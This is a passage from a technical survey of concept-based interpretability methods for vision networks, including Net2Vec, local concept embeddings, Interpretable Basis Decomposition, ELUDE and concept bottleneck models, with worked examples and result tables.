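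Zhou, Bau and colleagues acknowledge in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) that a concept often aligns with a combination of several filters. There are also too few filters for each concept to have its own. Fong and Vedaldi, in *Supplementary Materials for ‘Net2Vec’* (2018), list 256 filters in AlexNet's conv5, against 682 Broden concepts with outlines and 1,189 that they used for classifying whole images. Even if the concepts were spread evenly, each filter would have to serve 2.7 concepts from the first set or 4.6 from the second. In the first layer, which has 64 filters, the figures are 10.7 and 18.6.

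The counting argument has two weaknesses. It assumes that the network represents every concept in the dataset, but a network trained to recognize objects may not need to represent "ticket counter". Network Dissection also allows one filter to match several concepts, although it reports only the best match. Measurements are needed to determine whether combinations of filters represent concepts better than single filters do.

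### One weight per filter

Net2Vec, Fong and Vedaldi's method, leaves the network unchanged and learns one weight w_k for each filter. To segment a concept, meaning to mark where it appears, the method first applies the thresholds from Network Dissection and then adds up the weighted results:

M(x; w) = σ( Σ_k w_k · 1[A_k(x) > T_k] )

A_k(x) is the activation map of filter k. The bracket equals 1 at positions where the map exceeds the threshold and 0 elsewhere. The function σ maps the sum to a value between 0 and 1, and the predicted region is every position where that value exceeds 0.5. Training raises the values inside the concept's outline and lowers them outside. Because most concepts fill only a small part of an image, the training objective gives positions inside the outline a larger weight, equal to one minus the average share of the image that the concept fills.

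A second version predicts whether the concept appears anywhere in the image. It averages each map over its H × W positions and adds a constant b:

f(x; w, b) = σ( b + Σ_k w_k · (1/HW) Σ_ij A_ijk(x) )

In both versions, w is the concept vector. The classification version is linear in the activations, averaged over positions, but the segmentation version is linear only in the thresholded activations. If a filter's threshold is 5, activations of 6 and 60 contribute equally, and an activation of 4.9 contributes nothing.

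Net2Vec thresholds each filter's activations before combining them. Because thresholding is non-linear, a high IoU is stronger evidence that a concept is linearly separable in the thresholded activations than in the raw ones. For example, suppose two filters have thresholds of 5, and the concept is present at positions with activations (6, 0) and (0, 6) and absent at positions with (0, 0) and (4, 4). No straight line separates the two groups, because the segments joining each pair of points cross at (3, 3). After thresholding, the first pair becomes (1, 0) and (0, 1), while the other two points both become (0, 0), so a line can separate the groups.

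The segmentation version still depends on the individual filters. If raw activations are rotated, as in Bau and colleagues' test, rotating the weights in the same way leaves their weighted sum unchanged. The segmentation version applies a separate threshold to each filter before summing, so rotating the weights generally cannot compensate.

### What the combinations gain

In AlexNet, the learned combination segmented 75.7% to 91.6% of concepts, depending on the layer, at least as well as the best single filter. The gains reached 0.4 in IoU for segmentation and 0.5 in accuracy for classification.

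Combining filters may improve segmentation partly because several filters can cover more of a concept than one can. A single filter exceeds its threshold at only 0.5% of positions. If a concept fills 2% of the same set of positions, one filter can cover at most a quarter of it, while four filters that respond to different parts could cover all of it. This does not explain the gains in classification, which uses no thresholds.

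Ranking images by activation gives further evidence that a combination of filters represents a concept better than a single filter does. For the single filter that best matches "train", the first picture of a train ranks 27th. With the learned weighted combination, most of the top images show trains or similar-looking objects, such as buses.

Fong and Vedaldi also limited the number of filters each combination could use. Averaged over all concepts, classification accuracy stopped improving at about 40 to 50 filters, and this number was similar in every convolutional layer. For segmentation, the best number of filters varied by concept. Results for "airplane" and "sofa" kept improving as filters were added. Results for "bird" and "cow" were best with a small number and then declined slightly, and those for "tv monitor" declined sharply. Fong and Vedaldi attribute these declines to overfitting,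 where the extra weights fit peculiarities of the training images. For objects in general, they recommended 16 filters.

When a combination did worse than the best filter, the concept had either few training examples or very small outlines. Many of the small concepts filled about 1% of the image, which is fewer than two of the 13 × 13 positions in a conv5 activation map. In classification, nearly all the concepts that failed had fewer than 100 examples. These failures reflect the probe dataset and the coarse activation maps, so they are poor evidence that the network lacks the concept.

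Some filters also respond to more than one concept. In conv5, 13 of the 256 filters had an IoU above 0.15 for multiple concepts. One scored about 0.2 for "horse", "sheep" and "cow", and responded most strongly to the torsos of farm animals. Another matched "bicycle", "steering wheel", "paisley" and "labyrinth". Fong and Vedaldi suggest that such filters may respond to one coherent pattern for which people have no clear label, such as a round, swirly shape. If so, the filter looks shared only because Broden has no label for its pattern, a limitation that Zhou and colleagues also note for Network Dissection.

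The best filter for a concept can still match it poorly. In the first layer, one filter was the best match for 25 concepts, with scores ranging from 0.25 for "aquarium" to 0.00 for "wave", and only seven of the 25 passed Network Dissection's cut-off of 0.04.

### Adding and subtracting concept vectors

Every concept's vector has the same number of entries, so one can add and subtract these vectors, as researchers had done with word vectors. Fong and Vedaldi report that grass + blue − green gives a vector whose closest match is "sky", which looks like evidence that the meanings of concepts combine as their vectors do.

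The result is only weakly similar to the vector for "sky". Their cosine is 0.17, so the component of the result along "sky" accounts for about 3% of its squared length. A cosine of 0.17 would be unusual for two random directions in the 256-dimensional space of conv5. But "sky" is the best match among hundreds of concepts, and the closest of 682 random directions would have a cosine of about 0.19 on average. This comparison is rough because learned concept vectors are not random, but it does show that the evidence comes almost entirely from which concept ranked first rather than from how close it was.

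When Fong and Vedaldi grouped the segmentation vectors by similarity, "blue" and "sky" fell into the same group, together with "white" and "cloud". "Sky" may therefore have come first simply because adding "blue" to almost anything moves it towards "sky". Ruling this out would require comparing the result with "blue" alone, or with "blue" added to unrelated concepts.

Even a strong match would not establish additivity as defined earlier. If grass contributes a texture and a green colour that add perfectly, replacing green with blue gives blue grass, which shares the sky's colour but not its texture. The cosine can therefore be low even when additivity is perfect. These vectors are also detection weights, which may differ from the shifts that the concepts cause. A direct test would change only an object's colour, as Aubry and Russell did.

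Sums of concept vectors can also explain a whole class (see "Interpretable Basis Decomposition and classes as sums of concepts").

### One concept, two sets of neighbours

A concept's neighbours depend on whether its vector comes from segmentation or classification. "Mountain" is grouped with "rock", "cliff" and "badlands" among the segmentation vectors, but with "water", "boat", "sea" and "sand" among the classification vectors. The segmentation vectors for animals form one cluster. Among the classification vectors, cats and dogs, which are usually photographed indoors, are separate from sheep, cows and horses, and birds are near aeroplanes.

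The difference comes from the two training tasks. A segmentation vector is trained to separate a mountain from the lake in front of it, so responses to water are penalized. Classification only requires predicting whether the image contains a mountain, and a lake is a useful clue. A classification vector can be accurate but lack purity because it also responds to the concept's usual surroundings. TCAV also learns from whole-image labels, so its vectors can have the same problem.

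### One vector per image

Fong and Vedaldi describe Net2Vec as limited by its linearity. The method also gives each concept a single vector for all images, which averages over any variation in how the network represents it. Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade (2023), in *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions in Vision DNN Feature Spaces*, fit a separate vector to each image instead. A local concept embedding (LoCE) is the set of filter weights that best separates the concept from the background in one picture. It uses raw activations:

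P(x; v) = σ( Σ_k v_k A_k(x) )

Mikriukov and colleagues fitted 3,212 such vectors for 19 kinds of people, vehicles and animals in MS COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. They used six networks, three of them based on transformers, and examined how the vectors for each concept were distributed.

The vectors for one concept often formed several clusters. In the two networks built to locate objects, the vectors for "car" formed separate clusters for near, middle-distance and distant cars. The four classifiers had only the near and middle-distance clusters, perhaps because their training photographs mostly show objects close up. Vectors for different concepts also overlapped, especially those for "car", "truck" and "bus". Some of this overlap arose because annotators had labelled some identical regions as both car and truck.

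Mikriukov and colleagues compared methods by average IoU to find out how much is lost by representing a concept with a single vector. The table gives their results for the last layer tested in each network. "All filters" is Net2Vec fitted to the whole dataset, which they describe with the raw-activation formula above. "Cluster" uses the average vector of the best-matching cluster, and "own image" tests each LoCE on the image it was fitted to.

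| Network | Best filter | 16 filters | All filters | Cluster | Own image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| MobileNetV3 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| EfficientNet | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| DETR | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| ViT | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| Swin | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.55 |

Combinations of filters outperform single filters in all six networks, and the advantage is much clearer than in AlexNet. Sixteen filters are far too few for these networks, so the recommendation for AlexNet does not apply to them.

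The evidence against using a single vector is stronger in middle layers than in the last layer. In the last layer of EfficientNet, ViT and Swin, one vector for the whole dataset does about as well as a vector fitted to the image it is tested on. Failed fits lower the per-image averages somewhat, and in an earlier check on 950 images, about 10% of the fits in ViT's last layer failed. In middle layers, the single vector does much worse, scoring 0.40 against 0.65 for per-image vectors in EfficientNet and 0.45 against 0.75 in DETR. The per-image scores are an upper limit, because Mikriukov and colleagues do not expect a LoCE, which is fitted to one image, to work on others.

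A spread of vectors is also weaker evidence of a fragmented concept than it appears. Each LoCE separates a concept from one background, so the vector for a cat on a sofa can differ from that for a cat beside a dog even if the network represents both cats identically. In a layer with more filters than positions, many vectors can also fit the same image equally well. Mikriukov and colleagues treat the sensitivity to background as useful for finding similar scenes, but it means that some clusters, such as the small ones they report of people playing tennis and people skiing, may reflect settings.

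The several clusters for "car" are evidence against the single-direction claim, subject to the doubts about backgrounds, but the whole-dataset vectors' scores in the table show that one flat boundary can still find much of the concept. Later methods address curved or fragmented concepts (see "Concepts that no single direction captures").

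## Interpretable Basis Decomposition and classes as sums of concepts

TCAV tests one concept at a time, so its scores do not show how much of a class score several concepts account for together. *Interpretable Basis Decomposition for Visual Explanation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018) proposed a method that does. The last layer of a classifier has one weight vector for each class, in the same space as the concept vectors. Interpretable Basis Decomposition (IBD) writes the class vector as a sum of a few concept vectors, for example "wall", "sofa" and "table" for the class "living room", plus a residual that these concepts cannot express.

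### Learning the concept vectors

Zhou and colleagues took the object and part concepts from Broden and removed those with fewer than ten images, which left 660 concepts and about 30,000 images. They shrank each concept's outlines to the size of the last convolutional layer's grid. For each concept, they then trained a logistic classifier on that layer's activations to separate positions that show the concept from positions that do not. They trained the classifiers independently because one position can show several concepts, such as "car" and "wheel". They used 20 negative examples for every positive one and ran five rounds of searching for informative negatives.

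If w_c is the classifier's weight vector and m_c its mean, the concept vector is

q_c = (w_c − m_c) / ‖w_c − m_c‖

Dividing by the length removes the arbitrary scale of the trained weights. Subtracting the mean also changes the direction, so the classifier's accuracy is not an exact measure of q_c's accuracy.

The mean average precision of the classifiers was 0.625 for AlexNet, 0.691 for VGG16, 0.784 for ResNet18 and 0.804 for ResNet50, all trained on Places365 scenes. This measure is 1 when every classifier ranks all positions with its concept above all positions without it. The average can be high even if some classifiers are poor, and some concepts are harder to learn than the classes they explain (see "How the examples and the fitting method change a concept vector").

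### From a class vector to heatmaps

For class k, IBD looks for coefficients s_i and a residual r such that

w_k = s_1 q_1 + … + s_n q_n + r

An ordinary least-squares fit would make the residual r as short as possible. But ResNet18 has only 512 activations at each position, so an unrestricted fit with all 660 concept vectors could reproduce almost any class vector, and 660 random vectors would do just as well. Zhou and colleagues therefore keep the number of concepts small and require positive coefficients, because people find negated concepts harder to understand.

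The algorithm adds concepts one by one. At each step it tries every remaining concept, refits all the coefficients and keeps the concept that leaves the shortest residual. This greedy search is fast, but it may miss the best combination of a given size.

These sums let a user compare networks. All the networks tested used "shoe" for the class "shoe shop", but VGG16 also relied on "boot" and "price tag", while AlexNet's sum included "glass" and "check-in desk".

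To explain one image, IBD multiplies both sides of the equation by the image's activations a and adds the class's constant b_k:

score = s_1(q_1 · a) + … + s_n(q_n · a) + r · a + b_k

Each term s_i(q_i · a) is the contribution of one concept. In networks such as ResNet, a is the average of the activation vectors A_p over all positions p, so each contribution is also an average over positions:

s_i(q_i · a) = average over p of s_i(q_i · A_p)

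The values being averaged form a heatmap for the concept. The heatmaps of all the concepts and the residual add up to w_k · A_p, the class activation map (CAM). CAM is an earlier kind of heatmap that shows where the evidence for a class lies, but not what that evidence is.

Some networks have several non-linear layers after the last convolutional layer, so they have no fixed class vector. For these, Zhou and colleagues average the gradient of the class score over all positions, as the heatmap method Grad-CAM does, and decompose this average instead of w_k. The gradient depends on the image, so each image gets its own set of concepts. The terms also may no longer add up to the score. For example, if the score were the square of a single activation a, the gradient would be 2a, and multiplying it by a would give 2a², twice the score.

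### What is exact and what is assumed

When the last layer is linear, the contributions, the residual term and the constant add up exactly to the class score. This is true by definition, as with the interaction residual Δ. The sum would still be exact if someone swapped the labels "sofa" and "airplane", so its exactness is no evidence that the concept labels in the explanation are right.

The concept names in an explanation are accurate only if each vector responds solely to the concept it is named after. VGG16's explanations included "airplane" for a picture of a crosswalk and "sofa" for a picture of a market. Zhou and colleagues suggest that VGG16 may have been right for the wrong reasons. But an "airplane" vector that also responds to tarmac could produce the same explanation, and the decomposition cannot distinguish the two cases.

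IBD also drops the constant term of each concept classifier. The classifier detects a concept only when its reading exceeds a threshold, but IBD measures the concept's contribution from zero. A concept can therefore contribute to the class score at a position where its own classifier marks it as absent.

The decomposition residual can be a sign of an interaction that TCAV misses. In the earlier example with activations (a, b, ab) and a class score equal to the third activation, TCAV's score suggests that the class is unrelated to a. With (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) as the concept vectors for a and b, IBD assigns the whole class vector (0, 0, 1) to the residual. The user learns that the two concepts fail to explain the class, but not that they interact.

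Fitting concepts jointly can also prevent an irrelevant concept from appearing to matter. In another earlier example, concept a shifts the activations along (1, 0), concept b shifts them along (1, 1), and the class score equals the second activation, so only b affects the score. TCAV nevertheless gave a sensitivity of −0.71 for a. IBD's concept vectors are (0.71, −0.71) for a and (0, 1) for b, so it correctly writes the class vector (0, 1) as the vector for b alone.

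Reversing the score makes the class depend on the absence of b and changes its vector to (0, −1). The correct sum is −1 times the vector for b, but the positivity rule excludes negative weights. The best positive sum is 0.71 times the vector for a, with a residual of length 0.71. Positive sums can therefore mislead as well as leave things out, since this one includes a, which has no effect on the score.

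### How the dictionary changes the explanation

The coefficient of a concept depends on which other concepts are in the dictionary. Take the class vector w = (1, 0) and the concept vectors q_1 = (0.8, 0.6) and q_2 = (0.8, −0.6). With q_1 alone, the best coefficient is w · q_1 = 0.8, and the residual is (1, 0) − 0.8 · (0.8, 0.6) = (0.36, −0.48), which has length 0.6. With both vectors, each coefficient is 0.625 and the residual is zero, because 0.625 · (0.8 + 0.8) = 1 and the second entries cancel.

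Adding a third concept, q_3 = (0.96, 0.28), changes the result again because q_3 is closest to w, so the greedy search picks it first and then adds q_2. The last column of the table gives the share of the score that q_1 contributes for an image with activations (2, 1).

| Dictionary | Coefficients | Length of residual | Share of q_1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| q_1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 88% |
| q_1, q_2 | 0.625 and 0.625 | 0 | 69% |
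| q_1, q_2, q_3 | q_2: 0.35, q_3: 0.75 | 0 | 0% |

The network, the image and q_1 are the same in all three rows, so a concept's contribution depends on both the network and the dictionary. A contribution of zero therefore does not mean that the network does not use the concept.

The residual term can be small for one image even when the concepts explain the class poorly. With q_1 alone and activations (4, 3), the residual term is 0.36 · 4 − 0.48 · 3 = 0, although the residual vector has length 0.6. For activations (1, 1), the term is −0.12, so q_1 contributes 112% of the score.

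### The size of the residual

For one picture of a living room, "wall" contributed 24.8% of the score, "sofa" 9.3% and "table" 6.25%. The residual was 40.2%, and other concepts made up the rest. For a topiary garden, "hedge" contributed 20.99%, followed by "palm", "tail", "brush", "sculpture", "sheep" and "flower" at 3% to 8% each. The residual was 45.97%.

The decomposition explains these pictures better than average. For scene classification with ResNet50, Zhou and colleagues report a mean residual of 65.9% and conclude that the 660 concepts leave most of the network's behaviour unexplained. Adding concepts might reduce the residual, but they warn that it might never reach zero, because a network can use visual features that match no human concept.

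### What people made of the explanations

Zhou and colleagues asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to compare explanations for four networks trained on scenes. In the first experiment, the workers saw two explanations of the same decision by the same network, attributed to "Robot A" and "Robot B", and rated on a five-point scale which robot was more reasonable. Each explanation had at most four heatmaps, showing only the top 20% of pixels. For each network and pair of methods, at least 40 workers gave 200 ratings in total. On average, they preferred IBD to CAM, Grad-CAM and explanations built from the labels of single filters.

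This shows that people find the explanations plausible, but it does not test whether the named concepts influenced the network. A list of objects that belong in a locker room would look reasonable even if the network had not used them.

The second experiment kept the method fixed and compared ResNet50 with another network that had made the same prediction. With IBD, workers rated ResNet50 as more reasonable than AlexNet, VGG16 and ResNet18, and about equal to a mirrored copy of itself. IBD showed these differences more clearly than CAM did, and about as clearly as Grad-CAM or slightly more so. But ResNet50 also had the most accurate concept classifiers, so its explanations may have looked better because their labels were more often correct, even if its decisions were no more reasonable.

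### ELUDE: negative weights and an unlabelled remainder

*ELUDE* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) changes both restrictive parts of IBD by allowing negative weights and describing the remainder with a small number of unlabelled features. It starts from the true concept labels of each image instead of concept vectors. A linear model learns to predict the network's output from these labels, with a penalty that sets many weights to zero. A second linear model then adds information from the network's activations, but only through a small number r of directions. ELUDE fits the concept model first because the second model could otherwise copy the network's last layer and make the concepts redundant.

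The ELUDE paper applied its method to a ResNet18 trained on scenes, using 112 concepts from a different image collection, and counted how often the explanation predicted the same label as the network. A linear model with access to all the activations set the upper bound for this agreement.

| Task | Concepts alone | With unlabelled directions | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor or outdoor | 95.7% | not needed | 97.7% |
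| 16 scene groups | 46.2% | over 75% (8 directions) | 78.0% |

Six concepts were enough for the first task. "Sky", "tree" and "building" counted towards outdoors, and "floor", "wall" and "ceiling" counted against it. Negative weights also appeared in the second task, where "sky" lowered the score for shopping and dining scenes.

The 46.2% comes mostly from a few groups. The concepts alone recovered 99.0% of the predictions of "home or hotel" but none for seven of the 16 groups, partly because the image collection contains few examples of those groups. With all 365 scene classes, matching just over 70% of the network's predictions took 64 unlabelled directions.

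Some of the unlabelled directions had a recognizable meaning. One responded most strongly to castle-like buildings, and another had images of people eating at one end. A user could name such directions and add them to the dictionary. This is harder with IBD because its residual is a single vector for each class.

ELUDE's percentages measure how often labels match, so they are not comparable with the size of IBD's residual. Ramaswamy and colleagues also cite 65.9% as the share that IBD explains, but the IBD paper reports it as the share left unexplained. ELUDE predicts the output from the concepts present in the picture, so a high percentage does not show that the network itself computes those concepts. For example, "bed" may predict the label "hotel room" even if the network relies on curtains.

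The decomposition has another ambiguity, which remains even when weights can be negative. Adding the same vector to every class vector changes all the scores by the same amount, so the class probabilities stay the same, but the decomposition changes. For example, adding (0, 0.75) turns the earlier class vector (1, 0) into (1, 0.75), which is 1.25 · q_1, so q_2 gets zero weight. *Contrastive Concept Importance* (2026) instead divides the difference between two class scores among concepts. A vector added to both class vectors cancels in this difference.

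### Directions found without labels

IBD needs a dataset with outlined concepts. Doumanoglou, Asteriadis and Zarpalas (2023), in *Unsupervised Interpretable Basis Extraction for Concept*, looked for interpretable directions without one. They observed that one position in an image usually shows only a few of many possible concepts. Their method therefore rotates the activation space and learns a threshold for each new axis so that only a few axes exceed their thresholds at any position. Other terms in the training objective make sure that at least one axis exceeds its threshold at each position and that every axis is used. Network Dissection then names the axes.

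Doumanoglou and colleagues compared the unsupervised axes with IBD on two scores. The first adds up how well each vector matches its concept and allows several vectors to have the same label, while the second counts only distinct labels. The unsupervised axes did better on the first score and IBD on the second. Doumanoglou and colleagues take this as a sign that IBD may be limited by having a single direction for each concept. The evidence is weak, because duplicate labels can raise the first score, and in VGG16 even the network's original filters scored higher than IBD on it.

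They require perpendicular axes, arguing that independent concepts such as "car" and "red" should not affect each other's readings. They cite the average angle between IBD's vectors in ResNet18, which is 85.7 degrees, but random vectors in 512 dimensions are also nearly perpendicular, typically within about 2.5 degrees of a right angle. The smallest angle, 45.5 degrees, is more informative because it shows that two of IBD's concept vectors overlap strongly.

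*Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, the follow-up by Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), gives each concept two vectors, one for detecting it and one for the shift it causes. A concept's contribution at one position is the product of two numbers. The first is the dot product of the class vector with the shift vector, which can be negative. The second is the detector's reading minus its reading at a baseline where no detector indicates either the presence or absence of its concept. This addresses two of IBD's problems, the positivity rule and the missing thresholds. The method still leaves an unexplained residual and assumes that concepts combine linearly.

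### Named concepts from language models

Recent methods replace hand-labelled dictionaries with words. Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026), in *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, ask a language model for 25 visual concepts for each class, such as "pointy ears" for "cat". CLIP then scores how well each concept matches each region of an image. The method keeps these scores fixed and learns one non-negative vector per concept, so that multiplying the scores by the vectors approximates the classifier's activations. It decomposes the activations, whereas IBD decomposes the class vector.

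Unlike Zhou and colleagues, Akash and colleagues test whether the concepts matter by adding them to the activations or removing them. On 500 ImageNet classes with a ResNet34, their method scored 0.973 for insertion and 0.902 for deletion, where higher is better. FACE, a method with unnamed concepts, scored 0.952 and 0.939. When Akash and colleagues had their method learn the concept scores instead of taking them from CLIP, its deletion score fell to 0.507. The named concepts therefore capture much of what the classifier needs, though these tests do not check whether each vector represents the concept it is named after.

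Their explanations also give each concept a percentage, but the percentages for the chosen concepts always add up to 100%. The explanations have no residual like IBD's, so a user cannot see from the percentages how much the 25 concepts leave out.

In CLIP, the class vector is the embedding of the class name, and other words can serve as the dictionary. *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (2026) maps images and class names into one shared concept space. But *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings* (Peirone, Pistilli and colleagues, 2026) argues that a sum of word vectors cannot fully reproduce an image's embedding, because CLIP arranges images and texts differently. Its method instead aims to preserve the similarities between images. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026), which writes directions in CLIP's weights as sums of word vectors, reports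 that some of these directions probably also carry information that no human concept describes, as Zhou and colleagues warned.

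## Concept bottleneck models and concepts built into the network

TCAV, Net2Vec and Interpretable Basis Decomposition (IBD) all look for concepts in a trained network, and IBD leaves a residual that its concepts cannot express. A concept bottleneck model (CBM) has no such residual because it predicts a list of concepts from the image and then predicts the label from those predictions alone. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) applied this older idea to modern deep networks in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. To convert an ordinary network, they resize one layer to have one unit per concept and train each unit to match its concept, so the training images need concept labels as well as class labels.

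### Three ways to train the model

A CBM consists of a concept predictor g, which turns an image x into k concept values, and a label head f, which turns those values into a label:

ŷ = f(g(x))

The true concept values are c, and the true label is y. The loss L_C measures the error in the concepts, summed over all k concepts, and L_Y measures the error in the label. Koh and colleagues compare three training schemes.

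| Scheme | The concept predictor g minimizes | The label head f minimizes |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | L_C(g(x), c) | L_Y(f(c), y) |
| Sequential | L_C(g(x), c) | L_Y(f(g(x)), y), with g fixed |
| Joint | L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ·L_C(g(x), c) | the same sum, together with g |

The independent head learns from true concept values but receives predicted ones at test time. The sequential head can adapt to the predictor's errors. In joint training, the label error also changes the predicted concept values, and λ sets how closely they must follow the concept labels. As λ approaches 0, the model becomes an ordinary network, and a very large λ gives the sequential scheme. The predicted values can also pick up extra information that helps predict the label (see "Leakage in concept bottleneck models").

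A user can intervene by replacing a predicted concept value with the correct one and running the label head again. This is simpler than moving activations along a CAV, because the head receives the concept as a separate number. In a model that grades arthritis, for example, an intervention shows how the predicted grade depends on the value for "bone spur", but not how removing the spur would affect the patient.

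### Knees and birds

The first test used 36,369 knee X-rays from 4,172 patients. The model predicted the severity of arthritis on a scale from 0 to 3. Radiologists provided the ten concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, which they also use to assign the grade. Koh and colleagues dropped eight other clinical signs that were too rare to learn.

The second test used 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species and 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as whether the wings were a particular colour. Crowdworkers' attribute labels were noisy, so all photographs of a species received that species' majority label for each attribute.

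The table gives errors on new images. Errors for knees are root mean square errors, with concept values in standard deviations, and errors for birds are percentages of wrong answers. The standard network's concept errors come from linear classifiers fitted to its activations after it was trained.

| Model | Knee grade | Knee concepts | Bird species | Bird concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.529 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
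| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.527 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 0.543 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Standard network | 0.441 | 0.680 | 17.5% | 9.3% |

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy in knee grading. In bird classification, the independent and sequential models had error rates 6.5 to 6.8 percentage points higher than the standard network's, and the joint model's was 2.4 points higher. Knee grading is a favourable case because the concepts nearly define the label.

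Good concepts can also save training data. With about a quarter of the X-rays, the sequential model matched the standard network trained on all of them. Koh and colleagues analyse a simple case where the concepts depend linearly on d input numbers, and the label depends linearly on k concepts. Both carry noise, with variances σ_C² for the concepts and σ_Y² for the label. With many training examples, the independent model's error above the unavoidable minimum, divided by that of a standard model, is at most

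((k/d)·σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²)

For ten concepts, 1,000 inputs, σ_Y² = 1 and σ_C² = 0.1, this is 0.1. The advantage disappears if the concept labels are much noisier than the class labels.

In another experiment, they pasted each bird species onto its own type of background and shuffled the backgrounds at test time. The standard network then misidentified 62.7% of the birds, compared with 48% to 50% for the CBMs. Several species share each attribute, so the concept predictor's training images showed each attribute against many backgrounds, which made the background less useful for predicting it.

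### What corrections gained

Correcting two concepts reduced the error in the knee grade from over 0.4 to about 0.3. With all ten corrected, the independent model did best, because its head had learned from true concept values. Corrections made a joint model with λ = 0.01 slightly worse, because its concept values no longer matched the concepts closely enough.

For birds, Koh and colleagues corrected related attributes together, such as all wing colours. Accuracy improved substantially, but only after they had corrected several randomly chosen groups. The joint and sequential heads take unbounded scores instead of probabilities, so there was no obvious correct value to insert, and the researchers used the 5th or 95th percentile of the scores seen in training. A joint model whose head took probabilities responded better to corrections, but its error before any correction was higher, at 22.4%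 instead of 19.9%.

These gains are optimistic estimates because the simulated expert never makes a mistake. In the bird task, the corrections also reveal part of the answer, because the "true" attributes describe the species rather than the individual bird.

### Where linearity enters

Most of the concept predictor is a deep, non-linear network. Call the activations it produces just before the concept layer φ(x). In both experiments, a single linear layer then reads each concept:

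ĉ_j = w_j · φ(x) + b_j

A CBM relies on linear separability here, and the network can meet this condition because the concept loss trains φ as well as w_j. TCAV assumes that the concept is already linearly readable in a trained network, whereas a CBM trains the network to make it so.

Each concept also gets only one number, so the head cannot distinguish thin stripes from broad ones unless the list includes them as separate concepts. A factor with many values, such as wing colour, gets one number per colour, so the model does not need to represent the whole factor along one line.

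The label head may or may not be linear. Koh and colleagues used a small non-linear network for knees and a linear layer for birds. With a linear head, the score for a class is

score = Σ_j u_j ĉ_j + constant = (Σ_j u_j w_j) · φ(x) + constant

where u_j is the weight of concept j. The class vector is thus a sum of concept vectors, as in IBD, but with no residual.

In a linear head, each concept changes the class score by the same amount whatever the other concepts are. A linear head therefore cannot represent the earlier class of scenes in which a and b agree, even with perfect values for both, whereas a non-linear head can. When Koh and colleagues replaced the knee model's head with a linear one, accuracy before corrections was similar, but corrections helped less, and they could not explain why. For the independent model, whose head learned from true concept values, one possible reason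 is that the grade depends on combinations of signs.

Neither kind of head requires the activations φ to be additive, since predicting a concept accurately only requires a boundary that separates images with the concept from images without it. The concept loss also does not guarantee that each concept prediction depends only on its own concept. If two concepts always occur together in training, the model can confuse them without increasing the concept loss.

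### Linear probes on ordinary networks

The standard network in the table above was not trained to predict concepts. To test how well it still represented them, Koh and colleagues followed TCAV and fitted linear models, or probes, to its activations. For knees, the best of the several layers they tried gave an average correlation of 0.72 between predicted and true concepts, compared with 0.84 for the CBMs. For birds, they probed one layer and got an F1 score of 0.77, compared with 0.92 for the CBMs. The F1 score accounts for both missed attributes and false alarms, and its maximum is 1.

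This is evidence that ordinary training need not make concepts linearly readable, although a probe could also do poorly because the network has discarded the information. The knee experiment cannot separate these two explanations, but the bird labels make it possible to compare them. A bird's species determines all 112 of its attribute labels, and the standard network names the right species for 82.5% of the photographs. Looking up the attributes of the predicted species would produce errors only for the remaining 17.5%, and only where the predicted and true species differ. For this lookup to do as badly as the probe, those species would have to differ in more than half of their attributes, which is unlikely for birds that the network mistakes for each other. The network's output therefore probably contained more information about the attributes than the probe recovered.

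The gap is a matter of degree, since the probes still did far better than guessing. The networks were a ResNet-18 and an Inception-v3, while more recent work, cited earlier, finds that linear separability is widespread in modern vision models.

### Post-hoc CBMs

Few image collections have concept labels for every picture. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, therefore build the bottleneck on top of a finished network, which they leave unchanged. For each concept, they fit a linear classifier to 50 pairs of images with and without it, which may come from a different dataset. Its normal is a CAV, v_j. The concept value is the reading along this vector,

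ĉ_j = φ(x) · v_j / ‖v_j‖²

and a sparse linear head, which has few non-zero weights, learns to predict the label from these values.

Post-hoc CBMs rely on the linear scene-factor assumption more directly than the original CBMs do. Because the network cannot adapt, each concept must already have a usable direction, and a direction found in the probe dataset must represent the same concept in the task's images. The bottleneck also discards any part of the activations outside the span of the CAVs. In the earlier example with activations (a, b, ab), the CAVs for a and b are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), so the bottleneck removes the third activation. If the class depends on that activation, no linear head can classify all four scenes correctly.

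The head can also compensate for an impure concept vector, so that the impurity doesn't reduce accuracy. Suppose the activations are (a + b, b) and the vector for concept a is (1, 0), so its reading is a + b. If the label depends only on a, the head can subtract the reading for b and predict the label perfectly. The head's weight for b is then −1, although b has no effect on the label.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues also tested a hybrid that adds a linear prediction from all the activations, fitted after the concept part. The scores below are accuracy for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and birds, mean average precision for COCO-Stuff, and, for the two skin datasets, the area under the ROC curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for guessing.

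| Dataset | Original network | Post-hoc CBM | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.888 | 0.777 | 0.871 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.701 | 0.520 | 0.680 |
| COCO-Stuff (objects) | 0.770 | 0.741 | 0.768 |
| CUB (birds) | 0.612 | 0.588 | 0.610 |
| HAM10000 (skin) | 0.963 | 0.947 | 0.962 |
| ISIC (skin) | 0.821 | 0.736 | 0.801 |

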